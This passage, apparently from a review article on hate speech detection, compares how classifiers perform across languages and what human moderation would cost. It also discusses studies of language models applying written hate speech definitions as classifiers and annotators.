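| Language | Share of tweets that are hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% |
| German | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 0.19% | 11% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% |
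| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% |

The average is 15%, compared with 9.4% in HateDay. Average precision usually falls when hate becomes rarer, so the increase suggests that the political tweets had lowered the classifiers' scores. The new sample and the rechecked labels may also account for some of the increase.

Most of the failure remains after the definition changes. German had the largest known share of political hate, yet the best score in that language is still only 12%. Turkish has more than four times Portuguese's share of hate but a tenth of its average precision, so rarity does not explain the differences between languages either. The classifiers are much worse in some languages, and they confuse offence with hate under both definitions.

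Removing politics from the definition also leaves annotators with difficult cases. One of NaijaHate's example tweets calls members of IPOB "animals". IPOB is a movement that seeks independence for Biafra in south-eastern Nigeria, and NaijaHate labelled the tweet as hatred of people from the east. Another annotator could reasonably call it an attack on a political organisation, which would be non-hateful under Multilingual HateCheck's rules.

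### What human review would cost

If a classifier is too inaccurate to remove posts on its own, a platform can have people check the posts with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues found that moderators would have to check at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate in HateDay.

In Nigeria, moderators who checked the top 1% of tweets would catch 60% of the hate, and those who checked the top 10% would catch 76%. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so checking 1% means reading 9,200 tweets a day to find roughly 900 hateful ones. At 800 tweets per moderator per day, this would take 12 people. Checking 10% means reading another 82,800 tweets a day to find about 240 more hateful ones, or one in every 350. This would take 115 people in total, and nearly all the tweets they read would not be hate speech.

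In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues estimated the cost of this kind of review for all eight languages. They assumed that moderators check 100 tweets an hour and earn $20 an hour for English, with lower wages in countries where living costs less. One goal was to find 80% of hateful tweets. The other was to prevent 80% of the likes, replies and shares they receive, by checking popular tweets first.

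| Goal | Moderators per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |

The second goal is cheaper because most hateful tweets get little attention. Two thirds of them received no response in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate in German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the €50 million maximum fine under the German law then in force. For English, the cost would be 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% of worldwide turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act.

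Twitter was doing far less than this. Five months after the tweets were posted, 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone, including those that users had deleted themselves. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hate and 8.2% of the users who did not. The team estimated that the moderators Twitter reported in 2023 could have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hate in the six languages with staffing figures.

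Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because detection is technically impossible. The comparison with fines supports this conclusion, but the estimates are less cautious than the study suggests. They call their costs an upper bound because three people check each tweet, but those costs leave out management, training and software. The simulation also ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that engagement as prevented, although a real moderator would know which tweets were popular only after people had seen them.

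The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they check, but the study's own annotators did not. Of 423 hateful tweets, 103 were originally labelled hateful by all three annotators, 151 by two and 169 by only one. Three moderators who voted the same way and followed the majority would have left 40% of these tweets online.

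## Language models as annotators and classifiers of hate speech

A platform or research team can now include its definition of hate speech in the prompt, the instructions given to a language model, instead of training a new classifier for every definition. People also have many fewer posts to read. But this works as intended only if the model applies the written definition rather than a general sense of what is offensive.

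### Putting the definition in the prompt

A conventional classifier learns the policy from labelled posts, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. With a language model, the operator supplies the written policy along with each post, gets back a label and often a reason, and can change the policy by editing its text.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models built for this purpose. The company tested them by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A model can score this low on the combined test and still be accurate on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, for example,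 a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform its new models, and that these models are too slow and expensive to run easily on everything a platform receives. In some areas, its systems use small classifiers to pick out the texts that need further review.

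Prompts can separate concepts that older datasets merged. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) uses a prompt that requires two labels per tweet, one for offensive language and one for hate speech. Its definition of hate speech is nearly the same as that of Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, but their annotators had to choose between the two labels. In the prompt's worked example, someone celebrates a new apartment and calls the reader "bitch", and the correct answer is offensive but not hateful.

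*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) gives a model ordered rules for telling offensive posts from normal ones. The exceptions come first. Swearing for emphasis, affection or self-mockery is normal unless it attacks a particular person. The model checks the rules for offensive content, which cover insults to individuals, public figures and political groups, only if no exception applies. "I'm such a bloody idiot" is therefore normal, although it would look like a personal insult if the rules came in the opposite order.

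### One post under two definitions

The invented post "Communists are vermin and shouldn't be allowed to teach" attacks people for their political affiliation. The narrow definition in OpenAI's *Moderation* covers hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Liartis and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers political affiliation. The table adds two more posts for comparison.

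| Post | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Communists are vermin and shouldn't be allowed to teach." | Not hateful | Hateful |
| "Muslims are vermin and shouldn't be allowed to teach." | Hateful | Hateful |
| "Communism has failed everywhere." | Not hateful | Not hateful |

Only the first post's label should change between the two definitions. A model that gives it the same label both times has failed to apply one of them. If the narrow definition also makes the model stop flagging the post about Muslims, the model has become less likely to flag any post and has not applied the list of characteristics. Overall accuracy, which most experiments report, can't distinguish these outcomes.

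### Whether models follow the definition

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* breaks 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristics attacked and any exceptions, and recombines them into new definitions. Three small models were given these new definitions: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5 XL. Each model labelled 3,901 texts from each of three datasets, including HateCheck.

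Their basic definition of hate speech requires malevolent content "motivated by inherent characteristics" that members of a group share. Without that clause, it becomes a definition of offensive language. The table shows macro F1 on HateCheck, multiplied by 100.

| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| Offensive language | 77.6 | 78.6 | 74.4 |
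| Hate speech, basic | 80.0 | 78.2 | 74.9 |
| Hate speech, with a list of characteristics, its consequences and implicit hate | 76.0 | 81.7 | 75.4 |

About 130 of HateCheck's sentences abuse individuals or non-protected groups, so a model that followed both short definitions perfectly would score about four points lower with the definition of offensive language than with the definition of hate speech. Llama 3 scored 2.4 points lower, Flan-T5 0.5 points lower and Mistral 0.4 points higher. The researchers infer that Mistral's internal concept of hate speech is close to offensive language, which fits these scores. Llama 3 did best with no definition, possibly because HateCheck was in its training data.

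Giving Mistral a definition of hate speech with an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions reduced its error rate on harmless sentences that look hateful from 35% to 23%. But its error rate on harder hateful sentences, such as those with disguised spellings, rose from about 20% to 29%. The exception should not have affected those sentences, so it seems to have made the model more reluctant to flag posts in general.

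In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models: three versions of Llama 3, three Mistral models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, including Davidson and colleagues' tweets, OLID and the Jigsaw comments. Average accuracy was 80.3% when the prompt named only the category and 82.0% when it included the dataset's own definition.

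Across all prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected only 34.8% of their original errors, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% reported confidence. Casanova and colleagues call this "decision stickiness". Some of it may reflect mistakes in the gold labels. If a dataset breaks its own rules by labelling an insult non-toxic, a model that keeps calling the insult toxic is counted as wrong even though it is following the definition.

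The researchers also gave the models definitions from other datasets. The last column shows by how many percentage points the models flagged too many posts (+) or too few (−).

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers changed | Over- or under-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | Reference |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 |
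| Offensive language, from OLID | 81.9% | 10.9% | +5.1 |
| Toxicity in gaming | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 |

The models flagged fewer posts under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. Their reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it did not indicate when a definition was wrong for the data. The models did slightly better with one wrong definition than with the right ones. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have biased them towards it, or that the annotators may not have followed their own definitions closely.

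They found that prompts rarely correct errors, but that definitions matter a great deal. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition. Both findings can be explained if a definition mainly changes how readily a model flags posts. A poor definition could then lower accuracy considerably, and even a good one would leave many posts misclassified.

The researchers tried to predict which model would suit a task by asking each model to explain the concept in its own words and measuring how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets, so the measure accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy. It could help a team choose which models to try first, but they would still have to test them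 on labelled posts.

In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions of hate speech from more than 100 cultures, although 278 were platform policies, mostly translations of the same texts. They tested three definitions with language models on 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of them hateful. F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 for Llama 3, from 0.53 to 0.58 for Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.60 for Phi-3-mini. Changing the definition changed Llama 3's label for only about one post in ten.

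Korre and colleagues conclude that models rely more on internal knowledge than on the definition alone. In one of their examples, Llama 3 did not flag "Real friends don't let their friends get infected with communism", even under a definition that mentioned political views. The example is weak because the sentence attacks an idea, and many definitions of hate speech exclude such attacks.

A second test supports their conclusion better. They gave Llama 3 definitions based on Israeli, Syrian and Jordanian law, and a definition from a dataset of Levantine Arabic. The Syrian definition names only race, while the dataset's definition names seven characteristics and should cover more posts. Yet F1 was 0.74 with the Syrian definition and 0.32 with the broader one. The model flagged the same 190 posts with the Syrian and Israeli definitions, while the broader one shared only 55 flagged posts with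 any of the others. Llama 3 sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers counted refusals as "not hateful", which may partly explain this odd result.

All the models in these three studies are old or small. The 2026 models that Wang and Song tested did far better on HateCheck, but one of them still applied the definition too literally.

### Prompts in other languages

There is much less evidence on whether models follow a written policy in languages other than English. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) includes a multilingual test, but it measured performance in chat rather than in classifying texts under a policy.

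Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic tested Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on their 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments. They prompted the models for a single label covering "insults, hate speech, threats, harassment, or harmful sarcasm", so the results can't show whether the models distinguish hate speech from other abuse in these languages.

| Model | Video described? | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless comments flagged |
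|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 3.9% |
| | Yes | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 9.0% |
| | Yes | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 13.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | No | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 3.8% |
| | Yes | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 7.5% |

Every model performed better when given a short description of the video under which a comment appeared. The annotators knew the videos, so the description gave the models information that had influenced the gold labels.

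Gemini's lead depends on the high share of toxic comments in the data, which is 51%. If only 5% were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, Gemini's precision with context would fall to 0.23 and its F1 to 0.36. GPT-4.1 would have a precision of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.53, because it flags far fewer harmless comments. A platform where toxic comments are rare could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on the published F1 scores.

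Liartis and colleagues combined language models with lists of derogatory terms from the online dictionary Wiktionary. One part of their system looks for a listed term and uses a model to check whether the writer meant it in its derogatory sense. A second part uses a model to find attacks on identity without the list. The system flags a post if either part does. In tests on English, French and Greek, people rated the combined system above a language model alone.

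The lists contain 3,904 English terms, 1,644 French ones and 288 Greek ones, so they offer the least coverage for Greek, which also has the fewest other resources. They also broaden what the system flags. For example, telling a friend not to be a "sissy" counts as derogatory speech because the word perpetuates a stereotype about gay people, even if the friend is not gay. The prompt also includes an instruction to treat quotations as non-hateful, a case that HateCheck's rules left open.

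### How safety systems separate hate from harassment

Some systems, such as OpenAI's moderation service, come with a fixed definition of hate. The service has one category for hate and another for harassment, which covers harassing language "towards any target". The hate category covers only groups defined by listed characteristics, so hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Two further categories cover hate and harassment that include threats of violence or serious harm.

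By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed hate category, because the operator supplies the policy, which can separate hate from harassment or merge them. The table applies several written definitions to three sentences from the first section. The labels reflect what the definitions' wording implies, not the output of any model.

| Definition | "People of that faith are inferior" | "Our politicians are lazy, useless crooks" | "You're an idiot, Mark" |
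|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Hate | Harassment | Harassment |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Depends on the operator's policy | Depends on the operator's policy | Depends on the operator's policy |
| *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* | Hate speech | Offensive, possibly also hate speech | Offensive |
| Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

The sentence about politicians is uncertain in the third row because that definition, like Davidson and colleagues', lists no protected characteristics. A platform that wants to remove hate but allow insults to politicians could use the first definition, but the last would be unsuitable however accurate the model was.

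A model's results can change even when the definition of hate speech stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that users who rely on the scores may have to adjust their cutoffs.

### The same sentences in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured how much moderation systems disagree. They generated about 960,000 hateful English sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, an incitement to act. They added several hundred thousand positive and neutral sentences and ran the sentences through moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective.

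Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for Mistral Large, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Perspective. The standard deviation of the seven systems' averages was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The table shows the highest and lowest averages for four targets.

| Target | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
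| "Woke people" | 0.94 (Mistral moderation) | 0.42 (OpenAI moderation) |
| Christians | 0.97 (Mistral moderation) | 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
| Asian people | 1.00 (Mistral moderation) | 0.63 (Perspective) |
| Black people, named with the most severe slur | 1.00 (Mistral moderation and Claude) | 0.81 (Perspective) |

The systems agreed most on sentences targeting sexual orientation (average score 0.82), gender (0.77) and race (0.79), which also had the highest average scores. Scores varied most for groups defined by education (0.56) or by a special interest (0.50), such as animal rights activists.

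Fasching and Lelkes interpret the differences as unequal protection. This is reasonable when systems disagree about Christians or Asian people, but less so for "woke people", because a system that excludes politics from its hate category should give sentences about them a low hate score. The researchers left definitions out of the prompts to see what the models would do on their own. The results therefore show what an operator gets from a request to detect "hate speech", but are little evidence of how much the models would disagree if they all had the same policy.

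The scores also measure different things. The moderation services report confidence, the general models rated sentences on a numeric scale, and Perspective's score is for toxicity, though the study treated it as a score for hate speech. Even the two moderation services seem to use different cutoffs, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and about 0.63 for Mistral's, so a sentence scoring 0.5 would be removed in one system but not in the other.

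The positive sentences show the disagreement more clearly, because the gaps between scores are too large to be explained by systems using the scale differently. Mistral's moderation service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 or less. When a sentence praised Black people but named them with a slur, Claude's scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude seems to have treated the slur as hateful in itself, as Liartis and colleagues do, while OpenAI's service seems to have given more weight to the praise. Platforms could defend either rule, but they should know which one their classifier follows.

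The sentences come from templates and are all in English, so the study can't show how often the systems disagree about real posts. Newer versions may also behave differently. But a later review in *xList-Hate* (2026) also concludes that language models do not share one stable notion of hate speech.

### Replacing human annotators

There are strong practical reasons to use models as annotators. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that a human annotator labels 100 English tweets an hour for $20, or 20 cents per label, whereas OpenAI's moderation service is free. Models can also label posts in languages for which a team has no trained classifier, and they reduce the number of people who have to read abuse all day.

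Language models still agree with people less than the best pairs of human annotators agree with each other. The two annotators of the Balkan comments had a kappa of 0.87 with each other. Based on the published counts, the kappa between Gemini's labels with context and the annotators' final labels was about 0.65. Gemini was at a slight disadvantage because it had a short description of each video, while the annotators had the video itself. Even so, replacing one of these annotators with Gemini would make the annotation noticeably less reliable.

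It is also hard to know whose views a model reproduces. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned 16 personality types to four models, including Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that both the model and the assigned personality affected the labels. On the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, disagreement with the human labels often exceeded 70% for almost all the models. Annotators had called 76% of those tweets offensive but not hateful, so the models may have labelled offensive tweets as hateful. Assigning a personality doesn't ensure that a model represents people of that type, because nobody has shown that they would give the same answers.

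Using one model also removes the spread of opinion that descriptive annotation is meant to record. Suppose 60% of people would call each of 1,000 posts offensive. If a different randomly chosen person labels each post, about 600 posts get the label "offensive". A model that correctly predicts the majority view every time labels all 1,000 offensive. Running it again does not restore the disagreement if its settings make it give the same answer each time. Using several models would produce some disagreement, but as the seven moderation systems show, this may reflect their makers' cutoffs and rules more than differences between people.

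Models are therefore a better substitute in prescriptive projects, where everyone is supposed to apply the same rules. The main danger in these projects is that researchers can change their results by changing the prompt. Casanova and colleagues cite work by Baumann, Röttger and others, who call this problem "LLM hacking" and found that the choice of prompt can substantially alter a study's conclusions. Casanova and colleagues recommend testing several plausible wordings of a definition and reporting how much the results change.

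A team can also have people label a sample and compare the model's labels with theirs. The sample should include enough posts about each group the team wants to study. In tests by Fasching and Lelkes, the score at which the general models began to call a sentence hate speech varied with the group mentioned, a difference that average accuracy would not show.
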